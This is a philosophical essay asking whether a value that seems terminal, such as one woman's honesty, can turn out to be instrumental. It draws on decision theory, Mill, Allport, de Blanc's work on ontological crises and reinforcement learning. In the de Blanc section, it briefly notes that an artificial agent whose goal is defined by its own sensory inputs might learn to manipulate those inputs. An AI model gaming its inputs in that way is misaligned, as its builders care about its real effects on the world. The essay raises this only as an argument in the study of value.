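# Terminal Values and Heuristics: Can a Value That Seems Basic Turn Out to Be a Means?

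## What separates a terminal value from an instrumental value and a heuristic?

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. Philosophers also call it an intrinsic or final value. An instrumental value is something a person values because they believe it leads to something else they value. Most people, for example, want money for what it buys and would lose interest in it if no shop accepted it. A heuristic is a rule, such as "never lend money to friends", or a stored evaluation that a person uses instead of working out consequences. People can follow a heuristic without thinking about its purpose each time, and they may keep following it after that purpose is gone.

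Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about which things are ends. Hedonists, among them Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, include only pleasure and the absence of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a much longer list by the American philosopher William Frankena, which includes truth, friendship, freedom, just distribution and experiences of achievement. Whether someone values a thing as an end or as a means affects how she should respond to new facts. For example, someone who values equality only because she thinks unequal societies are unhappy would have to reconsider if she learned that they are not. If she also valued equality for itself, she would lose one argument for it but still value it.

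### The honesty case

Take a woman, Nora, who says that lying is bad in itself. Four different things may be true of her.

1. She values honesty for its effects and knows it. Liars lose other people's trust, and trust is what she cares about. She says "in itself" for emphasis, or because her children would abuse a rule with exceptions.
2. She values honesty as a heuristic whose purpose she has forgotten. She once had a reason, or her parents did: people find lies out, and get hurt. The reason dropped away and the verdict stayed. She is sincere when she says "in itself", and wrong.
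3. She values honesty for itself. Persuade her that some lie would help everyone and never come to light, and she would still count the lie as a cost.
4. Her value is mixed. Part of her objection to lying would go if the bad effects went, and part would stay.

If the first is true, Nora can say so when asked. The forgotten heuristic and the terminal value are hard to tell apart, because she would use the same words for both and may feel the same about both. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, attributes this to how people keep track of their goals. He writes that "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel different as moral beliefs the way sight feels different from sound, although most people who want to ban guns want it for the sake of something like saving lives. He also doubts that people store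 the full history of how they came by their values.

On his account, a stored evaluation works as a shortcut. Suppose that some state B usually leads to C, however one brings B about. A person who wants C can then save effort by aiming at B and no longer thinking about C. The shortcut fails when B doesn't lead to C. For example, someone who wants to drive to a shop wants to get into the car, but would not get in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. Nora's honesty might fail in the same way. Telling the truth usually keeps people's trust, but if she truthfully tells a colleague everything that a friend has said about him, she loses the trust of both. If her honesty is a heuristic for keeping trust, she ought to keep quiet, and would probably see this at once if she remembered what the rule was for.

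Yudkowsky deliberately starts with a flawed definition, in which instrumental values are desirable "strictly conditional on their anticipated consequences". He wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, and he would fight to keep it from her if he expected it to kill her. Saving her life is meant to be the terminal value. Yet he would not save her if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, so his wish to save her also depends on consequences, in a sense. The common-sense objection is that he does not value her life *because* it keeps black holes away. Consequences can outweigh a value without being the source of it. Yudkowsky's own remedy is a formal model of expected utility. So if Nora admits that she would lie to save a life, she has shown that honesty is not her only value, but she has not yet shown whether it is a means.

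### Hume's chain of "why" questions

The obvious way to find out which kind of value Nora has is to keep asking her why. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined doing this to a man who exercises. The man says he exercises to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thought the man could give no reason for hating pain, and that avoiding it was an ultimate end, which he does not pursue for the sake of anything else.

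Hume then gave a second chain of reasons. The man may also say that he needs health to do his work, that he cares about his work because he wants money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond pleasure. Health serves a different end in each chain, which shows that one thing can be a means to several ends. Learning that it no longer serves one of them therefore doesn't show that it is useless.

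Hume argued that the chain of reasons for wanting things must stop at something desirable on its own account. One thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, because a means gets its appeal from its end. Earlier in the same appendix, he wrote that if people were indifferent to the end, they would be equally indifferent to the means.

This is a good argument for a modest conclusion. It does not show that there is only one ultimate end, or that everyone has the same ones. Hume himself went straight on to call virtue an end, desirable "without fee and reward", though he added that this is for the immediate satisfaction it conveys. A hedonist will take that to mean that virtue is a means to satisfaction. So honesty could be the end of Nora's chain, but the argument does not show that it is.

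The chain is less reliable than it looks as a way of questioning Nora. Hume's man falls silent at pain because he has no further reason to give, but Nora may fall silent at honesty because she had a further reason and has lost it, and a listener couldn't tell the difference from the silence alone. She may also give a reason that was never hers. Pressed to explain her dislike of lying, she may reply "because people need to trust each other", since listeners accept that sort of answer, even though her dislike never rested on it. The regress argument shows that her reasons stop somewhere, but her answers may stop in a different place.

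### What a person values and what is valuable

So far the question has been what Nora values. Whether honesty is in fact worth having for its own sake is a different question, though people easily confuse the two. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) gives cases in which the value a thing has differs from how people value it. Money has only instrumental value, but a miser values it for its own sake. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it or knew what it could do. A tattered teddy bear may have no value at all, but the child who owns it values it for itself.

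Honesty may be worth having only for its effects, in which case Nora values it the way the miser values money. It may also be good in itself, even if some calculating neighbour of hers treats it as a tool. Evidence about what Nora would do if lying had no bad effects bears on her psychology, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions from it about the worth of honesty. People who deny that there are facts about value still need the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who take value judgments to express feelings, and to be neither true nor false, still have to tell intrinsic value judgments from extrinsic ones.

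Langton was amending an earlier proposal. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had treated two separate distinctions as one. The first is between final goods, which people value for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which they value for the sake of something else. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get their value from some other source. "Intrinsic" and "instrumental" are therefore not opposites. Terminal values, as defined above, are Korsgaard's final goods, and the older habit of calling them "intrinsic" obscures the possibility that a thing might be a final good because of its relation to other things.

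Objects with a history are the standard example. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers would not value an identical dress from the same maker as much, so they value this one for its relation to her, not for its cut or cloth. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a wish to feel connected with Diana may well help explain *how* people came to value the dress, but that they do not therefore value it as a means to that feeling. They compare the dress with a wilderness, which people may value as a place untouched by humans even if they could never visit it and so get nothing from it.

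The same answer applies to Nora. A desire for trust may help explain how she came to care about honesty, but she may now care about it for its own sake.

Some philosophers would instead assign the value to the state of affairs that Diana's dress exists, which they think is valuable in itself because Diana is now part of it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. Langton would treat such cases as neither means nor ends. Her example is Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. The ring is not a means, because he does not value it for its effects, and she does not call it an end, because he values it for the sake of something else. None of these views makes the dress or the ring an instrument, but if Langton is right, showing that a value is not instrumental is not enough to show that it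 is terminal.

In Korsgaard's own example, people may prize a beautifully enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but only if it is useful. Such a value is both conditional and terminal, which makes honesty harder to classify. If Nora values honesty in this way, she would stop caring about it in a world where it did no good to anyone, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she had valued it only as a means.

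### Causes and parts

A person can also want one thing "for the sake of" another without wanting it as a means. Suppose Nora says she is honest with her friends for the sake of friendship. She may mean that honesty creates and sustains friendships, the way exercise produces health. Or she may mean that honesty is part of what a friendship is, so that two people who lie to each other about everything important aren't friends, however pleasant their relationship is.

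In the first case honesty is a cause of friendship and separate from it, so anything else that produced friendship as reliably would do as well. In Yudkowsky's essay, a man is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when he hears that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there, so he orders a chocolate pizza instead. He loses nothing he wanted by giving up the drive. In the second case Nora cannot replace honesty in this way, because it is part of the friendship. Even if she kept all its effects, removing the honesty would remove that part.

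In *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post, the philosopher Richard Chappell accepts that people value mementos non-instrumentally, then asks whether such a thing is itself of ultimate concern or contributes value to some larger whole. An honest conversation might contribute to a friendship in this way. Nora may therefore value honesty "for the sake of friendship" without treating it as a means. Honesty may not be terminal for her either, since a part can be worth nothing on its own, like one note of a tune. She may value the friendship for itself, honesty included, and be indifferent to honesty between strangers.

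### Does the distinction mislead?

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that talk of ends in themselves did a good deal of harm. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he traced the idea of fixed human ends to Aristotle's picture of nature, in which an acorn grows as it does because the finished oak is already its goal. Scientists gave up that picture in the seventeenth century, and Dewey thought moral philosophers should have done the same. He replaced fixed ends with a continuum, in which the solution to one problem becomes the source of another and an end in one setting is a means in the next. For example, a student revises to pass an exam, passes to get a job, and takes the job to pay for something else.

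Dewey accepts that people enjoy things for themselves. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916), he describes a man who at different times enjoys talking to friends, a symphony, a meal, a book and earning money. Each is an intrinsic value while he enjoys it, not a means to something else. When two of them compete, he has to judge both by reference to some further end, and they become instrumental with respect to that end.

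Dewey's case against a timeless list of ends seems right, or at least Hume's argument doesn't support such a list. Dewey's case against the distinction itself is weaker. The same thing can be an end at one time and a means at another, but the two roles still differ. The student revises in order to pass, not the other way around. Some means are also not part of the end at all, such as the scaffolding that builders take down when they finish.

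The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that Dewey also thought conduct begins in impulse, which has no built-in goal, whereas the usual psychology begins with desires for particular states of affairs. Small children, for example, move about constantly without any end in view. Some of Nora's truth-telling may be like this, blurted out with no value of any kind behind it.

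In 1965, Monroe Beardsley went further than Dewey and argued that all value is extrinsic. He thought we can see that health is worth having without first deciding what is good in itself, because illness gets in the way of whatever people are trying to do. He also claimed that even if something had intrinsic value, nobody could know it, so the idea would be useless in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he overreached, since something might have intrinsic value even if we can't know that it does. His health example also shows only that health helps people get what they seek. It doesn't show whether what they seek is any good, which is the question Hume's chain was meant to reach.

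Beardsley questioned whether things *have* value in themselves. Even if they don't, Nora could still object to lies she knows are harmless.

The most serious doubt about the distinction comes from Yudkowsky, who accepts it. In a simple formal model, ends and means are different types of thing and can't be confused. But he finds a "mishmash" in human beings, where nearly everything has value under some condition and nothing is labeled as an end or a means. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to how much of Nora's objection to lying is terminal. We can still make the fairly small claim that, at a given time, she would stop valuing some things if she no longer believed they led to something else, and would keep valuing others. That is enough to make the four descriptions of her differ.

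### Two meanings of "revealed as instrumental"

Suppose Nora spends a year thinking about lying and concludes that honesty matters only because people need to trust each other. Her friends say her value has turned out to be instrumental. They could mean either of two things.

They may mean that honesty was instrumental for her all along. She valued it only because of a belief about trust, perhaps one she could not have put into words, and she discovered this during her year of thinking. In that case, her old statement that lying is bad in itself was false when she made it. Or they may mean that she has now judged honesty to be instrumental. She really did value it for itself, but she came to think that it did not deserve this, and she now cares about it only for its effects. In that case, her old statement was a true report of what she valued, and her values changed during the year. The miser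 who comes to his senses changes in this second way, because he loved money for itself and then stopped.

Nora would naturally say "I see now that it was always about trust" in both cases, so her saying it is weak evidence of which one is hers. It would help more to know how she reacted, before the year began, when someone described a lie that would damage nobody's trust. If she didn't mind, honesty was probably already a means for her. If she minded, and still minded once she was sure the lie wouldn't damage trust, honesty may well have been an end, or an end on some condition that the harmless lie still met.

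## Which values should change when beliefs change?

Nora may have discovered that she always valued honesty as a means to something else, or she may have stopped valuing it for itself. Decision theorists can state the difference exactly because they separate what a person believes from what she values. They use probabilities for how likely she thinks each outcome is and utilities for how good she thinks it would be, then combine the two to calculate how much each action is worth to her.

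### Penicillin for a sick sister

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky builds a decision out of four things: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. His sister has pneumonia. If she lives, the utility is 1, and if she dies it is 0. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. To get the expected utility of an action, he multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

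- giving penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- not giving it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

If penicillin gives a man's sister a 0.9 chance of surviving pneumonia and withholding it gives her a 0.3 chance, he should give it. Now suppose he comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. Yudkowsky gives no numbers for this case, but we can swap the two probabilities. Giving penicillin is now worth 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so he should withhold it. His sister's life still has utility 1 and her death 0, so he wants her to live as much as before. Only the expected utilities of giving and withholding penicillin have changed.

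The terminal values in this model are the utilities. Instrumental values don't appear because each action leads straight to an outcome. They appear once the steps in between are added. If an injection cures the patient by killing bacteria, then killing the bacteria has instrumental value, but only because of the probabilities that connect it with her recovery. Yudkowsky concludes that if the utilities stay fixed, instrumental values depend strictly on beliefs about facts. Two people who disagree about banning guns may therefore have the same utilities. Both may want less crime, but one thinks a ban would reduce it and the other thinks a ban would increase it.

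A planner doesn't need a separate terminal value for each means. People can open a car door to get into the car without valuing opening doors for its own sake. Similarly, a creature that valued only passing on its genes would still eat, because starved creatures pass on few genes. Yudkowsky mentions people who miss this and think the creature would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake.

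Yudkowsky thinks people often confuse the utility of an outcome with the expected utility of an action. He imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only because believing that he is well makes her happy. When someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice more than the alternatives. That is true, but it only means that the action had the highest expected utility, as does any action this ideal decision-maker chooses. The outcome she wanted was her son's survival, not her own happiness. Likewise, the fact that Nora prefers telling the truth doesn't show that she does it for the satisfaction.

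### From outcomes to whole worlds

"The sister lives" leaves a great deal open. She may recover completely or stay weak for years. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey allowed for this by treating the value of any statement A as an average over all the ways in which A could be true:

V(A) = Σ P(w|A) V(w), summed over all worlds w

Here w is a possible world, a complete description of how everything might be. V(w) is how much the person values that world, and P(w|A) is her credence that w is the actual world, given that A is true.

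V(A) can therefore change in two ways. In *Supposition and Choice*, Collins (1996) follows Jeffrey in calling a change doxastic if it comes from a change in the person's probabilities and valuational if it comes from a change in the values of the worlds themselves. Nora's year of thinking brought at most a doxastic change if honesty was always a means for her, but a valuational one if she stopped valuing it for itself.

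Jeffrey's formula measures how welcome the news of A would be, which is not the same as how useful A is. Suppose honest people mostly come from towns where people trust each other anyway. Hearing that a stranger is honest would then be good news about trust, even if honesty did nothing to produce it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the American philosopher David Lewis accepted Jeffrey's approach for measuring how desirable a state of affairs is, but used a causal theory for deciding what to do.

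Collins explains that to suppose A in Jeffrey's way, a person discards every world in which A is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the other worlds unchanged. In the causal version, she moves the probability of each world in which A is false to the most similar world in which A is true. A means gets its value from what it brings about, so it needs the causal version. For Nora, the relevant credence is therefore her credence that telling the truth would cause people to trust her.

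### Do the values of worlds stay fixed?

All this assumes that the value a person assigns to each world stays the same when her credences change. Lewis made this assumption, and *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) quotes his reason, which is that a fully specified world already includes everything that matters, even the truth about what is good. A person valuing that world therefore doesn't need her own opinions about what is good and can "just follow the built-in hypothesis". For example, a world in which Nora tells the truth and nobody trusts her already includes the lack of trust. If she comes to think that world more likely, she hasn't learned anything about how good it would be.

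Lewis later assumed the same about every statement, so learning that A is true would not change V(A). This follows from Jeffrey's formula if the worlds keep their values, because learning A does not change the relative probabilities of the worlds where A is true.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Lewis's assumption conflicts with Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey gave a fixed value, usually zero, to statements that are bound to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", because they aren't news to anyone. As Nora becomes certain of A, A stops being news too, so its value must approach zero.

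Schwarz argues in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that whether worlds keep their values when beliefs change is only a question of where to put the zero. In his example, an agent considers two worlds equally likely, one worth +1 and the other −1, and then learns that she is in the worse one. If worlds keep their values, hers is still worth −1 (Schwarz's post has +1, evidently a slip). If whatever she is certain of must be worth zero, it is worth 0. He compares arguing over which is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

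He seems to be right. Once Nora is sure that her friend told the truth, she can no longer hope for it, but she cares about honesty as much as before. Anyone comparing her values before and after a piece of news should measure both from the same zero point.

A harder problem arises when Lewis uses his assumption to try to refute the view that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.5 that she will tell the truth and 0.5 that it would be good if she did, and treats the two as independent. She then learns that at least one of them is true. Her credence that telling the truth would be good rises to 2/3, so on this view her desire to tell it should also be 2/3. But given that she will tell the truth, her credence that it would be good is still 1/2. Learning that she will tell it would therefore reduce her desire from 2/3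 to 1/2, contrary to Lewis's assumption.

Bradley and List reply that what Nora learned in such a case mixes fact and value. They describe each world as a pair, the facts about it and the truth about what is good. If a person's credence in each world is her credence in its facts multiplied by her credence in its values, then learning a plain fact doesn't change her beliefs about value. Suppose Nora is 60 per cent sure that honesty is good in itself. She will still be 60 per cent sure after learning whether it produces trust. So even if her terminal values are a kind of belief, they can stay the same while her beliefs about facts change, and they change when she changes her mind about what is good. Bradley and List don't claim that credences in facts and values are always independent in this way.

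They also doubt that the values of whole worlds are fixed. Their example is a decathlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres. She prefers worlds in which athletic merit depends more on jumping than on sprinting. If she learned that she was going to run well, she might prefer the opposite. But the example doesn't quite apply to Lewis's worlds, because a fully specified world already includes her time in the 100 metres. Her preference between standards of merit changes while her results are still open, and Lewis can allow that preference to depend on her beliefs.

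### Honesty at 13, 9 and 4

Suppose that Nora's honesty is mixed. Telling the truth is worth 4 to her for itself, and people's trust is worth 10. If these simply add up, a world in which she tells the truth and people trust her is worth 14, and a world in which she tells the truth and nobody does is worth 4. The value of honesty then depends on her credence that it yields trust:

- credence 0.9: 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 13
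- credence 0.5: 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 9
- credence 0: 0 × 14 + 1 × 4 = 4

The last 4 is the terminal part, which remains when she no longer expects any trust in return. The fall from 13 to 4 comes only from her change in belief, since the world with that trust was worth 14 to her throughout and the world without it was worth 4. To her friends, the fall might look like she is losing her principles.

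The calculations assume that lying brings no trust. If Nora thinks there is a 0.3 chance that people would trust her even if she lied, then lying is worth 3, and honesty at its best is ahead by 10, not 13. Its lead falls to 4 if she thinks lying and telling the truth are equally likely to win people's trust, however likely that is. Someone could therefore remove the instrumental part of her honesty by persuading her that lying wins trust just as well, without persuading her that honesty never does.

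### Black holes and burglars

The model removes the problem of the black hole that would swallow the Earth if Yudkowsky saved his sister. Outcomes in the model don't lead to further outcomes, so "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own utility.

A black hole would soon kill his sister too, so a cleaner case is one in which curing her would kill ten strangers. If each life, including hers, counts as 1, he should not cure her, because curing her saves one person and not curing her saves ten. But if the ten strangers die anyway, a world in which she lives is still better by 1 than one in which she dies. Her life therefore counts as much as it did before, and in the first case he lets her die only because ten other lives count for more. By contrast, if she gets well and everything else he cares about is the same, he doesn't mind whether she had any penicillin.

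That comparison assumes that her life counts for the same amount in every world. Conditional terminal values, like the one people place on Korsgaard's frying pan, don't work that way. Nora might value honesty for itself wherever people trust her and see no point in it where nobody does. Here are the values of four worlds for three versions of her:

| World | Mixed value | Honesty only a means | Honesty valued for itself, given trust |
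|---|---|---|---|
| She tells the truth and people trust her | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| She tells the truth and nobody trusts her | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| She lies and people trust her | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| She lies and nobody trusts her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As Nora's credence that honesty yields trust falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0, the value of honesty falls from 12.6 to 7 to 0 in both of the last two columns, although honesty is purely a means in one and an end in the other. The two cases differ when Nora considers a lie that would leave people's trust intact. She gives up nothing by telling it if honesty is only a means, but she gives up 4 if she values honesty for itself given trust.

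Yudkowsky is right that instrumental values depend on beliefs about facts, but a value that depends on such beliefs isn't always instrumental. It may be terminal under a condition. For example, many people think they owe the truth to a neighbour but not to a burglar who asks where the silver is. If one of them learns that the man at her door is a burglar, she should stop valuing honesty towards him at once, even though her terminal values haven't changed.

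### Savage's small worlds

Nora probably wants trust for the sake of other things, such as company, help when she is ill and people to do business with. If so, the figure of 10 is itself an expected value, an average over what trust might lead to. The statistician Leonard Savage recognised this problem in his own theory of rational choice. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he calls the simplified situation that a person reasons about a "small world" and the full situation the "grand world". His example is a lottery in which a player may drive away a car, lead away a goat, face a firing squad or stay as he was. These are the final consequences in the small world, but in the grand world each is like an act with uncertain results of its own. The winner of the car, for instance, may use it to get to a better job or may drive it into a ditch. Savage adds that a cash prize is a chance to choose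 among purchases that the winner could not otherwise afford.

Something can look terminal in a model just because the person who made the model did not trace its consequences any further. Savage worked out that it is safe to stop, roughly, when the difference in value between two prizes does not depend on the events that decide who gets them. A lottery normally meets this condition, because a car is worth the same to the winner whichever number is drawn.

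Treating trust as a final consequence with a fixed value may misstate the value of honesty, because the value of trust can depend on the same circumstances that determine whether honesty earns it. Suppose Nora will move to either a market town or a farming village, and thinks them equally likely. Trust would be worth 16 to her in the town, where she would buy and sell on credit, and 4 in the village, so on average it is worth 10. Suppose also that honesty earns trust only in the town. If she treats trust as a final consequence worth 10, she will calculate the benefit of honesty as 0.5 × 10 = 5, but it is 0.5 × 16 = 8. An observer who knew that honesty was worth 8 to her for its effects, and assumed that trust was worth 10 everywhere, would wrongly infer that her credence in honesty earning trust was 0.8 instead of 0.5.

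More generally, Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his rules for rational preference, and have the right utilities, while the probabilities that fit a person's preferences in it differ from her real ones. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by such a model, but he had no practical test for spotting one. He also conceded that the idea of a final consequence in the grand world "takes the grand world pretty seriously".

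Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a small world. Savage explained this limit with two proverbs, *look before you leap* and *cross that bridge when you come to it*. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a person in a small world can always look before she leaps, while in a large world there are bridges she can't cross until she comes to them.

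Jeffrey's possible worlds are meant to avoid the problem, since a complete description of everything leaves nothing out, but nobody can list those worlds or value each one. Nora has to reason with a small world, and whatever she treats as final in it will keep its value when her beliefs change, even if she doesn't want it for itself. The model shows which values should change once someone has decided which things are ends, but it can't be used to make that decision.

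### Learning what a thing is

So far, Nora's new beliefs have been about what honesty leads to. She may also learn that something is not what she took it for. Suppose she values a ten-year friendship for itself, then finds out that someone has been paying the friend all along to report on her. The effects may have been just what she thought, since they did have good evenings together and he did help her move house. She will still value those ten years much less, because she valued them as a friendship and they weren't one. This doesn't show that she valued them as a means.

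Jeffrey's formula can handle this case. Nora always valued a world with a true friend differently from a world with a paid informer. She has moved her credence from the first to the second, and none of her terminal values has changed.

The formula fails when a new belief introduces worlds to which a person never gave a value. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to describe its surroundings, including the things and states it takes to exist. He imagines a machine built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. Quantum physics then replaces the machine's classical physics, and atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model. The machine's goal now refers to something that may not appear in its new description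 of the world.

One solution is to define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc rejects this because people who build a machine care about what it does to the world. Its inputs are only a proxy for that, and it might learn to manipulate them. If human values were defined this way, Yudkowsky's mother would care only about believing that her son is alive.

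De Blanc translates the old values into the new model. For each new state, he finds the old states it most resembles, assigns each a probability, and gives the new state the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities. He chooses the match so that each model predicts what happens in the other as closely as possible, including what the agent would see. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers a fifth cell. In the best of ten runs, the right end of the new corridor got a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

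That was an easy case, because the right end looks the same to the agent in both corridors. If its goal had instead been the third of the four cells, de Blanc's figures would give full value to the fourth of the five cells and about half to the third. Whether this is right depends on why the third cell mattered. It might have mattered because it was next to the right end or because it was two steps from the left, and the match between the corridors doesn't show which. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

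He adds that humans face such crises too, and that we should find out how they deal with them. Wei Dai's 2012 essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* discusses the human case. A man might face such a crisis if he leaves food at a shrine so that his grandmother's spirit will not go hungry, and then comes to believe that there are no spirits. Yudkowsky proposes rescuing the value where possible. When people learn that something they care about consists of unexpected parts, they should by default keep caring about it and restate the value in the new terms.

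One contributor to *Which values are stable under ontology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks people kept valuing each other after they found out that people are collections of atoms and not immortal souls. He also suggests that real values always survive such discoveries, perhaps by definition. Another contributor disagrees, and doubts that everything about people comes down to physics. The appeal to definition is also too easy, because if a value counts as real only when it survives, no discovery could count against the claim.

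Rescue works best when something in the new account plays the same role as what was lost from the old one. A person made of atoms still talks, remembers and feels pain, so most of what people cared about is still there. But nothing in the new account plays the role of the grandmother's spirit. The man may decide that he was really honouring her memory. He may be right, or he may have replaced the old value with a new one. As with Nora's year of thinking, he would say the same thing in either case. The LessWrong contributor also allows that acting as if one valued such a thing may have been a heuristic that led to good results. For example, the offerings may have brought the family together once a month.

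The man could also keep his value and stop leaving the food only because he no longer believes in spirits. He would still think it just as bad for his grandmother's spirit to go hungry, but he now gives no credence to worlds where that happens. If he had doubts about spirits all along, he may already have had a view about how good a world without them would be, and then he faces no crisis.

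## How does a means come to be wanted for itself?

An ideal decision-maker stops valuing a means as soon as she stops believing that it leads to anything she wants. People are slower, and some never stop. Mill gave the example of money in *Utilitarianism* (1863). At first it is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it only for what it buys. Many then come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it may even grow while their desire for the things it could buy dies away.

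Mill explained this by association. A man who has often got what he wanted by paying for it comes to connect money with satisfaction, until just having money makes him happy. Mill thought people come to want power and fame in much the same way, though each also seems to give some pleasure directly. He gave the same account of virtue. In his view, people have no original desire to be good, but being good brings them pleasure and especially protects them from pain. If Nora's parents praised her for owning up and punished her for lying, she may have been honest at first to win praise and avoid punishment, and later come to care about honesty itself.

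Mill thought people should love virtue for itself, even on occasions when it does no good, because love of virtue makes a person a blessing to others, whereas love of money, power or fame often makes her harmful to them.

As a hedonist, Mill also had to fit these new ends into his theory that people desire only happiness. He claimed that money and virtue, once people want them for themselves, are parts of their happiness, as music is for someone who loves it. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore found a "naked and glaring contradiction" between Mill's admission that people desire money for itself and his argument that they desire only pleasure. Moore seems right that a miser's coins are not part of anyone's pleasure. Mill could answer that having the coins pleases the miser, but perhaps it pleases him because he wants them. Someone who rejects Mill's hedonism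 can still accept what he wrote about association.

Mill also distinguished desire from will. People may keep doing something from habit after they stop desiring it, sometimes without noticing until afterwards. So once the original reason for Nora's honesty is gone, she might still want to be honest, or she might tell the truth only from habit.

### Allport's retired sailor

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. Many psychologists in the early twentieth century had instead traced adult motives back to a few instincts. In one of Allport's examples, a sailor may first go to sea to earn a living, but still long for the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker. In another, a student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed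 in the subject for life. Similarly, a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards lose him money.

His most striking case is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and the neighbours, or hopes he will support her when she is old. She comes to love him through caring for him. He grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now blame her for indulging him, but she stands by him. None of her original reasons still supports what she does, and some now count against it.

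Allport also cited experiments on animals. Rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often performed it when they were full. Olson put collodion, a fluid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month later, their ears showed no trace of irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than other rats did.

The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to this kind of theory. If practice gives a habit a driving force of its own, people should feel an ever stronger urge to walk and get dressed. Allport replied that only an unfinished skill has this force. A learner is eager to drive, but once he can drive well he does it to get somewhere. Scholars and craftsmen never finish learning, so their interest lasts. This answer is reasonable for scholarship but fits honesty less well. Nora finds telling the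 truth easy on most days, and she isn't practising to get better at it.

Allport's examples show that people can keep doing something after losing their original motive for it, but they don't rule out a new motive. The workman may now want to think well of himself, and the banker may miss his shipmates. Allport also counts phobias, stammers and nervous tics as autonomous, along with a scientist's devotion to research. Hardly anyone with a tic wants to have it, so persisting without its original motive isn't enough to make something a value.

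### Planning and stored values

Research on learning gives a more exact account of this. A person can choose an act by planning, which means working out what the act will probably lead to and how much she wants that now. She can also rely on a stored value, a running record of how well the act has turned out. Psychologists call planning "model-based", because it needs a model of what leads to what, and the use of stored values "model-free". Stored values save effort, but they don't record *why* an act turned out well.

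In the simplest version, the learner corrects the stored value a little each time she acts:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the value. Suppose that α is 0.5, and that when Nora is a child, her mother praises her whenever she owns up to something. The praise is worth 10 to her each time. After four occasions, Nora stops caring about praise.

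| What happens | Worth of the praise | Stored value of owning up | Value by planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She owns up once | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| She owns up a second time | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| She owns up a third time | 10 | 8.75 | 10 |
| She owns up a fourth time | 10 | 9.4 | 10 |
| She stops caring about praise | 0 | 9.4 | 0 |
| She owns up a fifth time | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| She owns up a sixth time | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
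| She owns up a seventh time | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

If Nora plans, owning up loses all its value as soon as she stops caring about praise. If she relies on the stored value, owning up is still worth 9.4 to her, so she keeps doing it. But the stored value halves each time she owns up and gets nothing she wants, so after three more occasions it is down to about 1.2.

With this kind of learning, an aversion to doing something can last much longer than a liking for doing the opposite. Suppose her parents' punishments gave *lying* a stored value of −9.4. Because she then avoids lying, she never finds out that nobody punishes her for it any more, and the value stays at −9.4.

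### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal is planning. An experimenter trains the animal to work for a reward, makes the reward worthless to it in a different setting, then lets it work again without delivering the reward. An animal that plans should slow down at once, while one that relies on a stored value or a habit should at first work as hard as before, because it has had no bad experience of the work itself.

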